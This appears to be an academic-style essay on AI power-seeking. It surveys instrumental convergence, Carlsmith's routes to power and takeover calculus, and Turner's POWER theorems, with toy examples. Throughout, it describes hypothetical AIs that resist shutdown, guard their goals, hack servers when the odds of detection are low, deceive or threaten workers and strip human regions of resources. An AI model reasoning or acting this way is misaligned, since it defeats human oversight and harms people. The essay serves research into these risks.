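# Which forms of power a power-seeking AI would pursue, and how its world model shapes them

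## Goals, power and world models

In AI research, power-seeking is behaviour by which an AI system gains or keeps control over things that would help it reach its goals. Since the late 2000s, several researchers have argued that sufficiently capable AI systems would seek power almost whatever their goals were, and that people could lose control of their own future as a result. "Power" covers very different things in these arguments. In *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) list survival, energy supply, money, social and political influence, and technological development as the standard examples. An AI that sought only electricity would call for different precautions from one that sought influence over voters, so it matters which of these a given system would seek, and whether the list is complete.

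### Agents and their goals

An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes that its design or training has set it to favour. A robot that goes out for coffee at its owner's request is an agent. Its final goal, the outcome it pursues for its own sake, is coffee on the desk. To achieve that, it needs money, a working lift and enough charge for the trip. These are instrumental goals, which the robot pursues because they help it get the coffee. Staying switched on is also an instrumental goal because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead (repeated in Tarsney 2025, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*).

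The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. Most people value their own survival for its own sake. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) points out that designers could build an artificial agent that places no final value on its own survival, but that in a fairly wide range of conditions it would still have instrumental reasons to survive.

Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, counts a system as goal-driven if it selects actions because they promote some goal. This definition does not require feelings. Some philosophers object that a system must also "give a damn", which they think requires a body and a place in a social world. Bales gives the objection some weight but doubts that it is decisive, because meeting the weaker definition may be enough to make an AI's pursuit of power worrying. A language model fits that definition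 best when a surrounding program gives it an objective, carries out the plans it writes and feeds the results back to it.

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some instrumental goals serve a very wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them, so people could predict part of an agent's behaviour while knowing almost nothing about its final goal. He also claims that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. This is why these arguments usually start by assuming that the agent's final goal is unknown.

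That inference has a gap, because an agent may not pursue everything that would be useful to it. Whether it does also depends on the costs, risks and alternatives. Gallow writes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might well help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. Thorstad (2026) adds in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that even a proof that agents will pursue power would leave open how much of it they will pursue; most people who like money, for example, do not rob banks. The thesis is therefore still in dispute, as is the question of which version of it is needed.

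"Power" is also hard to define. Bales, following the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, uses it to mean roughly those things, such as money, that help many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives. Gallow worries that definitions like this can make it trivially true that power is useful. If power is the ability to pursue one's ends without sacrificing anything, then it is useful by definition, but we still don't know what it would look like for an agent whose ends are unknown. Levinstein and Rushing distinguish three senses of the word, and most fears of catastrophe are about one of them, control over resources that matter to people. A more concrete definition avoids some of these problems. A form of power is a particular kind of thing that an agent can control to shape outcomes, such as money, computing power, access rights or influence over people.

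### What a world model contains

Whether any of these things looks useful to an agent depends partly on its world model, which is its internal representation of what exists, what causes what, and its own situation. Researchers use the term loosely. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) defines a world model, in its core sense, as a model that predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and an action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) includes any learned representation that captures something of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and supports understanding, prediction or decisions. The broader sense suits a discussion of power better, because an agent could be wrong about its environment's structure, state or dynamics, or simply represent them differently from people.

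One part of a world model is the set of things it represents. A coffee-fetching robot may represent doors, lifts, cups and cashiers but not the café's lease. This omission need not be a defect. As Zhu notes, a model of the atmosphere captures the properties that matter for forecasting and leaves out the rest. The model may also represent the agent itself, and it can do so in more than one way. Bostrom observes that software can switch bodies or make exact copies of itself, so preserving one particular machine need not matter much to it. A program might instead represent "itself" as whatever carries its goal forward.

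A world model can make good predictions without capturing causation. Suppose the robot has recorded that the café's lights are on whenever coffee is on sale. When it sees the lights on, it can predict that coffee is probably on sale, but it does not follow that switching them on at midnight would get it coffee. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) explains the difference using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal knowledge. The bottom rung is seeing, the probability of *y* given that one observes *x*, written P(*y* | *x*). The middle rung is doing, the probability of *y* if one makes *x* happen, written P(*y* | do(*x*)). The top rung is imagining, which covers questions such as whether the robot would have got the coffee had it left ten minutes earlier. An agent that plans needs at least the middle rung. Zhu makes a related point about models that learn from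 video alone, with no record of who did what. They average over whatever actions the people in the footage happened to take, which limits their use for choosing actions.

The last part is the agent's estimate of its current situation. The robot cannot see the whole building, so it has to infer from its past observations and actions which floor it is on and whether the café is open. Engineers call the resulting probability distribution over possible states a belief state, and "belief" in this literature often means no more than that. Zhu gives the standard two-step method for updating a belief state. The agent first uses its causal knowledge to predict how things have changed since its last observation, then uses Bayes' rule to correct that prediction with the new observation. Say the robot is 80% confident after the prediction step that the café is open, and then it sees a dark window. If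 an open café has dark windows 10% of the time and a closed one 90% of the time, the robot's confidence should fall to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. A second robot with the same inventory and causal knowledge, but no view of the window, would still set off for the café.

*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) divides world models more finely, listing seven components for agents built on language models. These include models of what tools do, of the task and of other agents, though the paper acknowledges that the components overlap in practice.

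### Explicit and implicit models

Some AI systems, such as Google DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, have a world model that an engineer could point to. As Oh describes it, MuZero compresses its recent observations into an internal state, predicts the next internal state and the reward that each candidate move would bring, and searches a tree of these predicted futures before it acts. It learned to do this for board games and Atari video games by playing them, without access to the rules. It predicts only what matters for choosing a move, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the picture on the screen. Another system, Dreamer, instead uses its explicit model to practise in imagined sequences of events, so it improves with far less experience of the real environment.

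Other systems have no such component. A language model learns mostly by predicting the next piece of text, and its internal representations contain whatever it has learned about how the world works. Oh calls this an implicit world model. Model-free reinforcement learning seems at first to involve no world model at all, because the system learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward, without building a predictive model.

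Richens and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that any agent that performs close enough to optimally on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. Someone who knows the agent's goals and how it acts on them could in principle extract that model. The proof assumes that the agent observes its environment fully, which the coffee robot does not. Still, the lack of a simulator in a system's design is poor evidence that the system has no world model, though it does make the model's contents harder to find out. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* reports that in current agents built on language models, the pieces of the world model are scattered across prompts, network weights, stored documents, tools and controlling code, where they are hard to inspect and update.

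### The Markov decision process

Much of the theory of power-seeking uses the Markov decision process, a simple mathematical model of choice over time. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, introduces the model with a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office and runs on a rechargeable battery.

The process has two states, battery high and battery low. The robot's actions are searching for cans, waiting for someone to bring it one and, only when the battery is low, recharging. Transitions are the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. Reward is a number the robot receives at each step, here one point per can and a penalty of three points if the battery dies and a person has to rescue it. The textbook leaves most of the quantities as letters, but the table uses illustrative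 numbers instead.

| State | Action | Next state | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Search | High | 0.5 | 2 |
| High | Search | Low | 0.5 | 2 |
| High | Wait | High | 1 | 1 |
| Low | Search | Low | 0.5 | 2 |
| Low | Search | High, after a rescue | 0.5 | −3 |
| Low | Wait | Low | 1 | 1 |
| Low | Recharge | High | 1 | 0 |

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to carry everything about the past that still makes a difference. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of taking each action. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how much less:

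G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 39% of its full value, and if γ is 0, only the next reward counts.

Consider the robot with a low battery. If γ is 0 it should wait, because waiting brings 1 point, recharging brings nothing, and searching brings −0.5 on average. If γ is 0.9, waiting for ever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 points. The alternative is to recharge now, search whenever the battery is high and recharge whenever it is low. Writing V for the value of being in each state under that policy,

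V(high) = 2 + 0.9 × [0.5 V(high) + 0.5 V(low)]

V(low) = 0.9 V(high)

which gives about 13.8 for high and 12.4 for low. Recharging wins, and with these numbers it wins whenever γ is above two-thirds. Since recharging earns no reward, a full battery is purely an instrumental goal, and the robot has reason to pursue it only if the future counts for enough.

In a Markov decision process, the set of states corresponds to the world model's inventory, the transitions to its causal knowledge, and the agent's estimate of its current state to its view of its situation. The table describes how the office works. The robot's world model is its own version of that table, which may be incomplete or wrong. When the robot cannot observe the state directly, the problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, and the robot chooses its actions based on its belief state instead of the state itself.

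A person or a training process also has to choose the state encoding, which divides the world into distinct states. Sutton and Barto call such choices "more art than science". The two-state version doesn't distinguish a working charging station from a broken one, so no policy written in those states could respond to a threat to the station. The boundary between agent and environment is also a choice. Under Sutton and Barto's rule, anything the agent cannot change at will is part of the environment, usually including a robot's own motors and sensors.

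Most mathematical results on power-seeking use this framework, including those about POWER. POWER is Alexander Turner's measure of how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions.

### Three views of which forms an AI would seek

Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argue that an agent with almost any final goal has reason to pursue the same forms of power, including survival and resources. Levinstein and Rushing argue that the forms worth pursuing depend on the agent's goals and situation, and Gallow reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. Maomei Wang, in *Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?* (2025), argues that they depend on the agent's world model, so an AI whose model was unlike a human one might pursue forms of power that people have not thought of instead of the familiar ones.

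## The view that almost every goal calls for the same forms of power

In 2008 Stephen Omohundro presented a paper called "The Basic AI Drives". In the transcript of that presentation, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he predicts that a chess-playing robot built without very careful design would fight attempts to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. By a drive he means a tendency that an agent will act on unless something explicitly counteracts it. He expects the same drives in almost every sufficiently powerful AI system that picks the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whether its engineers used neural networks or theorem provers.

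Bostrom turned this idea into a list of five instrumental goals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, better cognition, better technology, and resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. He points out that most people have an instrumental reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

### Survival and fixed goals

The argument for self-preservation is that an agent can't pursue its goal after someone switches it off. An agent that aims to play good chess, for example, will then play none, so, as Omohundro (2016) puts it in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, "you should try to keep yourself from being turned off". Bostrom's version is more guarded. It requires that the goal extend into the future and that the agent be able to help achieve it by being there, and even then the agent has reason to care about survival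 only "to some degree". An article in Scientific American goes much further, claiming that a coffee-fetching robot would have a strong incentive to disable its off switch or even kill anyone who might interfere. That claim needs the extra premise that resisting would set back the robot's goal less than the risk of interruption would.

An AI trying to survive has more to do than prevent its own shutdown. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), a later statement of the argument, adds physical hardening, data stored in several places, computer security and the ability to detect deception. Making copies of itself also helps, because losing one of many copies matters less than losing the only one.

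The second instrumental goal is to keep one's final goals as they are. If someone changed the chess robot's goal to include draughts, it would play less chess, so its present goal gives it a reason to resist the change. That is also a reason to seek control over its own code and over anyone who could alter it. Bostrom considers keeping one's goals more fundamental than survival, at least for software that can copy itself, because a copy with a different goal may not serve the original's goal.

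Both men allow exceptions, several of which involve other agents. Potential partners may refuse a deal because they don't trust an agent to keep its side. The agent could then gain by adopting a final goal of honouring its commitments and letting the partners verify the change. Omohundro adds that a very poor system might accept payment to change its goals so that it promotes a company's products.

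Even in Omohundro's own example, the useful forms of power also depend partly on what the goal refers to. He imagines that the chess robot has an internal register that counts its wins. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can increase the number directly, without playing chess. It would still have reason to stay switched on, but chess books and tutors would be useless to it.

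### Cognition and technology

Better thinking helps an agent choose better actions, whatever its goal. Omohundro argues that a system has reason to improve its algorithms early, because each improvement is made once and benefits the system for the rest of its life. He also expects self-improving systems to become more rational in the economist's sense. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, spending money and energy on each trip with no lasting gain. An AI that can inspect its own design has reason to remove all such weaknesses, whereas evolution and markets remove only those that a competitor is already exploiting.

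Bostrom doubts that this pressure toward cognitive improvement is so general. An agent with slightly inconsistent beliefs loses money only if it meets a clever bookmaker and agrees to bet. An agent with reliable expert advice may not need much intelligence of its own. The sea squirt larva swims until it finds a rock and fixes itself there for good, then digests part of its brain because it needs it less. Bostrom measures the value of information by how much it would improve the results of the agent's best decisions. In the standard model, information never has negative value, but it has zero value if it would not change any decision. He expects cognitive improvement to be extremely valuable in the special case where an agent has fairly unlimited goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence.

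The forms of power here are computing power, access to one's own code, and sources of information. Omohundro lists trading, spying, breaking in and better sensors as ways to get information.

Bostrom treats technology as more efficient ways of turning inputs into whatever the agent values. For a program, that might be a faster algorithm, and for an agent that builds things, it might be cheaper materials or more precise manufacturing. His most ambitious example is a self-replicating spacecraft. He adds that whether a technology counts as an improvement depends on whose goals are used to judge it. Handloom weavers acted rationally in opposing mechanised looms, since the machines made their skills worthless. Even an AI with no rivals might decline to develop a technology that required too many resources, did not serve its goals, or could threaten its own stability.

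### Resources

Omohundro thinks that having more of the basic resources, which he lists as space, time, free energy and matter, helps with almost any goal. In his example of a chess robot, the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money to pay for books and tutors. He concludes that it would have reason to break into computers and rob banks, because its goal gives it no reason not to. He lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways to get resources from others.

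Bostrom argues that even an agent with a modest goal can have reason to keep acquiring resources. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips can make them and then use more resources to check repeatedly that it counted correctly. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if using resources has no downside and the agent has nothing better to do, it has no reason to stop. An AI that cares only about what happens on its home planet could also use resources from elsewhere to build defences, or computers that work out how to run the planet better.

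Both replies assume that resources take very little effort to acquire. Bostrom expects this to be true with mature technology, since one self-replicating probe could start the colonisation of much of the observable universe. He accepts that expansion may not be worth the resources it uses for an agent without such technology, and that an agent facing equally powerful rivals may find nothing left to take. In a footnote he adds that an AI might think it was in a computer simulation run by another superintelligence, and its instrumental reasons could then depend on its guesses about the simulation. The argument therefore already depends in places on what the AI believes about its situation.

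Bostrom thinks people can predict that a superintelligence would seek resources, but not the specific steps it would take. He writes that an agent may pursue the instrumental goals on the list in ways "that do not readily occur to us", possibly using physics that nobody has discovered. "Resources" is also a broad category, so it could include a form of power that people have no name for.

### Carlsmith's routes to power

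In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) describes more specifically what an AI would have to control in a world full of people. With more computing power, it could run more copies of itself, run them faster or train new systems. It could hack, buy, rent or manufacture the computers it needed, although a chip factory costs billions of dollars. It could get money by stealing, investing or selling services, or it could win influence over people who already have money. Automated factories, laboratories and weapons would be easier to control than ones that needed human workers. Where it did need workers, it could pay, persuade, deceive or threaten them. It might also seek broader social influence, for example by lobbying, shaping political debate or weakening the institutions that would respond to it.

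Carlsmith's remaining routes include secrecy, coordination between copies, new technology and the capacity for destruction. He stresses that any of these could fail. An AI that is good at hacking would still have to beat the defences of its time, and secret research may need a laboratory that people would notice. The main route could also be peaceful, such as selling valuable goods and services. He offers these routes as illustrations and expects any real case to involve factors that people are very poorly placed to anticipate.

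Carlsmith's general argument makes two claims. The first is that power is extremely useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition". This is the kind of trivial truth Gallow worries about, and it doesn't settle which things count as power. The second claim is empirical, that control over money, computing power, infrastructure, skilled labour and social influence helps with a very wide variety of objectives. Only the second claim supports a list of specific forms of power.

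As one piece of evidence, Carlsmith cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world of movable blocks and ramps. The training rewarded hiders for staying out of sight and seekers for spotting them, with no direct reward for touching objects. Both teams still learned to take control of the blocks and ramps. The hiders locked away ramps they had no direct use for, because the seekers could use them to get past the hiders' defences. Carlsmith acknowledges that the environment was very simple and that the researchers seem to have designed it to see whether tool use would emerge. The experiment supports the idea that agents can learn to control whatever matters in their environment. It gives less support to any particular list of forms of power, because the objects that mattered, such as ramps, were specific to that simulated world.

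A common objection is that most people don't seem especially hungry for power, even though they can plan and understand what power brings. Carlsmith attributes this to their circumstances. Most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, though few would devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company. An AI that could gain power more easily than people might therefore seek more of it, even if its goals were no more ambitious than theirs.

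### Strategic awareness as an assumption about the world model

Carlsmith limits his argument to agents with strategic awareness. These agents plan with world models that represent reasonably accurately the effects of gaining and keeping different forms of power over people and the environment. Roughly, such an agent could answer questions like "what would happen if I had access to more computing power" about as well as a person could, and would use the same knowledge to plan. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, plans its moves but lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the board.

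This condition already assumes a lot about the AI's world model. The model has to represent computers, money and people, and capture causation well enough for the agent to work out what would happen if it took control of them. It also has to represent the agent's own situation, including the fact that someone could switch it off. Two agents with the same final goal could behave very differently if only one of them had such a model.

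Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University website, uses a similar point against Omohundro. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the set of moves and positions its designers gave it to search, so by definition the program cannot win by stepping outside the board, however much computing power it has. This is a good objection to the idea that making an ordinary chess program faster would lead it to rob banks, but it has less force against Omohundro's robot, whose model is supposed to include the roboticist and the plug. Defenders of instrumental convergence can accept the objection as long as they expect future systems to have broader models.

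Carlsmith gives reasons to expect AI systems to plan with a broad model of the world. Many tasks people want done seem to benefit from such planning, and the cheapest way to train a capable system might produce such a model even if developers did not ask for one. He also gives reasons for doubt, including that many valuable tasks, such as translation, seem not to need this kind of planning.

Carlsmith uses human performance as his rough standard, which also makes convergence on familiar forms of power more likely from the outset. An AI that understands money and computing power about as well as people do will probably notice the same uses for them. Wang's objection concerns AIs whose world models differ more from human ones.

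### From recognising a route to choosing it

An agent can know about a route to power and still never consider it. For the most extreme case, an AI that tries to take over the world, Carlsmith's 2024 essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* therefore adds the condition that the AI's search over plans must include a plan for takeover. He calls this takeover-inclusive search.

An agent's search could leave out a power-seeking plan for two reasons. The agent might not consider a plan that it would reject at once, just as someone asked to fetch a coffee doesn't consider taking over the world to make sure of getting it. Or it might overlook a plan that it would have chosen, like a sociopath who would feel no guilt about robbing an elderly neighbour but never thinks of it. The difference matters for safety because better search would change nothing in the first case, but in the second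 it might lead the agent to seek power with no change in its goals.

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith extends this condition to smaller acts of "going rogue" and says the AI needs a world model sophisticated enough to recognise the paths to power and its benefits. The AI must also act on plans and stick to them long enough to carry them out. It must care about some outcome in the world over a long enough period to get the power and use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to hack into extra computers, however useful they would be.

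Even then, seizing power has to beat the alternatives. Carlsmith admits that some of his earlier work left instrumental convergence too amorphous on this point. He now compares the AI's best plan for gaining power with its best plan that leaves power alone. Put as a simple expected-value calculation, the first plan wins when

p(A − I) − (1 − p)F > S

Here *p* is the chance of success, *A* the value of the power gained, *I* the agent's aversion to what it would have to do to get that power, *F* the harm to the agent if it fails, and *S* the value of the best alternative. Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system, steal $10 million and go on the run, with a 50% chance of success. Suppose keeping her job is worth 10 to her (*S*), the money in exile is worth 40 (*A*), her aversion to the lying and stealing is 10 (*I*), and the harm from failing is 20 (*F*).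 The theft is then worth 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 20 = 5, which is less than 10, so she keeps her job. If success were certain, the theft would be worth 30, and she would steal.

Classic arguments for AI catastrophe, such as Bostrom's, tend to imagine an AI that could take over very easily and in many different ways. In that case *p* is close to 1, and the AI can probably find a route it has little aversion to, so *I* is close to 0. The only remaining question is whether *A* is greater than *S*. Carlsmith thinks the classic case relies heavily on the assumption that takeover is this easy, and that the answer is much less clear without it. The value of *A* also depends on what the AI would end up controlling. For example, a peaceful kingdom might be worth having, but much less so if taking it requires destroying it with nuclear weapons.

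### Free options and costly resources

The claim about resources has a part that holds for every goal. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, state it as follows. Let Π₁ be the set of policies an agent can follow now, and Π₂ a larger set that includes all of them. Write V(π) for the expected value of policy π, given the agent's objective, its history so far and a particular model of the environment. Then

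sup V(π) over Π₂ ≥ sup V(π) over Π₁

where "sup" means, roughly, the best value attainable. The agent can always ignore its new options and do what it would have done anyway. If its best policy is worth 7, a new one worth 4 leaves the best at 7, while a new one worth 9 raises it to 9.

The result assumes that the old options keep their value and stay available without any added penalty. Unlike the theorems on POWER, it doesn't depend on an assumption about how goals are distributed. But it doesn't guarantee any improvement, because the new options may be useless, and it doesn't show that a trained system would use them well.

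In practice, getting resources takes time, changes the environment and may provoke a response. Suppose the chess robot expects to win 60 of its next 100 games, or 70 if it breaks into a server for more computing power. If there is a 20% chance that its operators notice and disconnect it before the first game, the break-in gives it an expected 0.8 × 70 = 56 wins, so it should leave the server alone. The break-in increases its expected wins only if the chance of disconnection is below one in seven.

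Those figures depend on the robot's model. If the model leaves out the operators, it predicts 70 wins, and the break-in looks like the better choice. Sienicki and Sienicki note that an action that looks useful in an inaccurate model may fail or make things worse. They also warn against inferring too much from success stories. Even if the strongest chess programs had the most computing power, something else could explain their success, so getting more might not help this robot.

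If an agent can get extra resources without giving anything up, they cannot lower the best result it could achieve, whatever its goal. Otherwise, whether they are worth acquiring depends on the goal, what the agent must give up and how others respond, which is why Bostrom's argument is strongest for an AI with mature technology and no rivals. The first point holds for any added option, however trivial, so it cannot show which resources an agent would seek.

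## What the mathematical results on power-seeking prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked for what share of possible goals a given choice would be best, rather than whether an extra option could ever hurt an agent. They wanted to clarify a dispute between researchers such as Omohundro, who expected capable agents to seek power, and critics who thought this view projected human instincts onto machines. Their answer assumes no instincts and uses only which states of the environment lead to which others.

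### The definition of POWER

Turner and colleagues use a Markov decision process but leave the reward function open, because the agent's goal is unknown. They adopt a common philosophical view of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For any one reward function, the best total reward available from a state measures how well an agent with that goal could do from there. POWER averages this figure over many reward functions, with two corrections:

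POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)], with R drawn from D

Here *s* is a state and γ is the discount rate. The reward function *R* gives each state a number, R(s), which is the reward for being in that state. *D* is a probability distribution over reward functions, which represents an assumption about which goals an agent might have and how likely each one is. V*(s, γ) is the highest expected total reward any policy could earn from *s* under *R*, with later rewards discounted by γ. *E* is the average over reward functions drawn from *D*.

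The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in *s* and its choices can't change that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. For example, an agent that receives 0.5 at every future step has a discounted future total of 0.5γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the factor gives 0.5 again. POWER is therefore roughly the future reward per step that an agent could expect if it acted optimally, averaged over the goals it might have.

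An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER, so power-seeking in this sense is always relative to the alternatives.

### An example with four end states

Suppose an agent starts in state 1 and can go down to state 3 or right to state 2. If it goes to state 3, which might represent shutdown, it stays there forever. From state 2 it can move to state 4, 5 or 6, where it then stays forever. Let each state's reward be an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1, and let the discount factor γ be very close to 1, so that the agent's total reward depends almost entirely on where it ends up.

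The arithmetic needs one fact about random numbers. The chance that *n* independent draws all fall below *x* is xⁿ, so the average of the largest draw is

∫₀¹ (1 − xⁿ) dx = n / (n + 1)

An agent that can choose among *n* end states will pick the one with the largest reward, so its average reward per step equals that reward.

| State | End states within reach | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 4, 5 and 6 | about 4/5 |
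| 2 | 4, 5 and 6 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 3 only | 1/2 |

The agent should go right whenever the largest of the four end-state rewards is at state 4, 5 or 6. Each end state is equally likely to have the largest reward, so going right is best for three-quarters of reward functions. Going right is also more POWER-seeking than going down, because it leads to a state with POWER of 3/4 instead of 1/2. The agent still loses a little POWER by going right, since it can no longer reach state 3.

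The share of reward functions for which the agent should go right also depends on how patient the agent is. Going right is better when the reward at state 3 is less than (1 − γ) times the reward at state 2 plus γ times the largest reward at states 4, 5 and 6. That sum averages (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4, so the share is 1/2 + γ/4. It is 72.5% when γ is 0.9 and falls towards 50% as γ approaches 0, because the agent then compares only states 2 and 3.

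The result does not depend on the uniform distribution. Any four different rewards, such as 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. A patient agent goes down in the six where state 3 gets the highest reward, and right in the other 18.

### The theorem on environmental symmetries

Turner and colleagues generalise this kind of count. In the example, if an assignment of rewards makes going down best, swapping the rewards of states 3 and 4 gives an assignment that makes going right best. Every reward function that makes shutdown best therefore has at least one partner that makes staying active best, and in this example it has three.

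In the theorem, an option is a pattern of visits to states that some policy would produce. Suppose that two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, and that the larger part contains a copy of the smaller one: after some states are relabeled, every option in the smaller part matches an option in the larger part. Then, for any reward function, the action leading to the larger part is optimal under at least as many rearrangements of the rewards among the states as the action leading to the smaller part. It also tends to seek more POWER, where "tends" again refers to a comparison across rearrangements.

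Exact copies are rare in complicated environments, so Turner and colleagues prove a result that compares only the long-run outcomes an agent could reach. It applies to agents that care only about their average reward over an unlimited future. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost stays in a "game over" state, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. Avoiding the ghost is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them don't resemble the game's usual score.

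"Most" here refers to a count of rearrangements, not to the probability that a real AI system will have one of these goals. POWER also depends on the choice of *D*. If the only goal in *D* is to be in the shutdown state, that state has the most POWER.

Seeking POWER is also not always optimal. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, only a third of reward functions make it optimal to move to a state with POWER of 3/4 rather than one with POWER of 2/3. This can happen because POWER averages the size of the rewards an agent could get, so large gains under a few reward functions can outweigh small losses under many.

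### Staying active and keeping options open

The theorem directly supports two items on the familiar lists. One is staying active, because models of this kind usually represent shutdown as a state with no way out. The other is keeping options open. For example, a robot crossing a room will tend not to break a vase right away, since it can break the vase later but cannot mend it.

Money and influence over people do not appear in the theorem. To apply it to money, one would have to show that an agent's options with money include a copy of all its options without money, plus others. That is plausible if the agent gives up nothing to get the money. But earning money takes time and may close off other options, so the options with money may not include such a copy. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that patient optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, and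 they say they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER would disempower other agents.

The mathematical results also assume a finite environment that the agent observes completely. They rely on counting states under a given encoding, and the choice of encoding is disputed.

### Why an indifferent agent takes resources

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) builds resources into its model. The model's universe consists of separate regions, each with its own state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one. The resources it sends to a region determine what it can do there, and its actions can consume resources, return them or produce new ones. The agent assigns a value to each region's final state and follows the plan with the highest total.

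An agent is indifferent to a region if every state of that region is worth the same to it. Anything such an agent does there can only serve its aims elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term "cheap lunch" for a plan that returns all the resources it uses in a region and yields something extra, such as building solar panels that eventually return the energy used to build them. If the agent can fit a cheap lunch into one of its best plans, it loses nothing by taking resources from a region it is indifferent to. If those resources also let it achieve more elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan takes something from the region. The same is true of an agent that cares about the region, if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

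They illustrate this with a toy world called the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it permanently and yields one unit of energy. It can use one unit to change a 0 into a 1. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, but may weight some regions more than others.

Suppose people live in region H, which contains the bits 1, 0, 1, and another region, G, contains 0, 0, 0. Each 1 in G is worth one point to the agent, and the bits in H are worth nothing. If the agent leaves H alone, it can burn one bit in G to flip another, which earns it one point. If it burns all three bits in H, it can flip all three in G and earn three points. Even if each 1 in H were worth a quarter of a point, burning the whole region would still be the best plan.

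If each 1 in H is instead worth two points, the agent keeps both 1s there. It burns two bits in G, uses the energy to flip the 0 in H and the last bit in G, and ends with seven points. The people in H keep all their bits, but if they wanted the middle one to stay at 0, the agent has gone against their wishes. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that a powerful agent of this kind would either strip a region or rearrange it to suit its values.

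They use the model to answer several reassuring arguments. In the model, an AI trades with people only as long as trade brings in more than force would, so it won't always choose trade over robbery. Even though space contains far more energy and matter than Earth, an agent that can take resources from both will do so unless stripping Earth uses up more resources than it yields, and sunlight alone delivers roughly ten million joules a day to each square metre of land.

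The model supports resource-seeking much more directly than the theorem on symmetries does, but this is partly because resources are defined as whatever lets the agent take more actions. They could be energy, matter or a piece of technology, and the proof does not identify what would count as a resource for an actual AI. In the model, the agent is also separate from its environment and in effect knows the outcome of every plan.

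Neyer (2022), in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, objects to these simplifications. An AI running in a data centre depends on chip factories, power stations and the people who run them. If it did not fully understand these dependencies, it could destroy something it needed by taking what looked like spare resources, so looking after people might be its safest plan. Richard Ngo, who writes about AI risk, replied in the comments that this was a good argument against suddenly killing everyone, but not against gradually automating people away. Neyer accepted the distinction but doubted that machines could replace people cheaply. What such an AI would take therefore depends on how well it understands its supply chain, and the model leaves that understanding out.

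### Agents that do not choose optimally

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that much of the counting argument holds without optimal choice, which matters for real AI because no real system chooses perfectly. The argument instead requires a retargetable decision procedure. Roughly, this means that whenever the procedure picks an outcome from a small set, someone could make it pick from a larger set by rearranging its settings, for example by swapping the values of two outcomes.

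Suppose that Pac-Man can die, get a cherry or get an apple, and that these outcomes have values of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death has the highest value in two of the six possible orders, so an agent that picks the most valuable outcome survives in the other four. An agent that picks the least valuable outcome also survives in four, and one that ignores the values and picks at random survives two-thirds of the time. All three tend to survive because two of the three outcomes leave Pac-Man alive, which requires no skill at pursuing a goal.

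Turner and Tadepalli also prove a stronger version. If every setting that leads to the small set has *n* distinct counterparts that lead to the large one, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to the large set.

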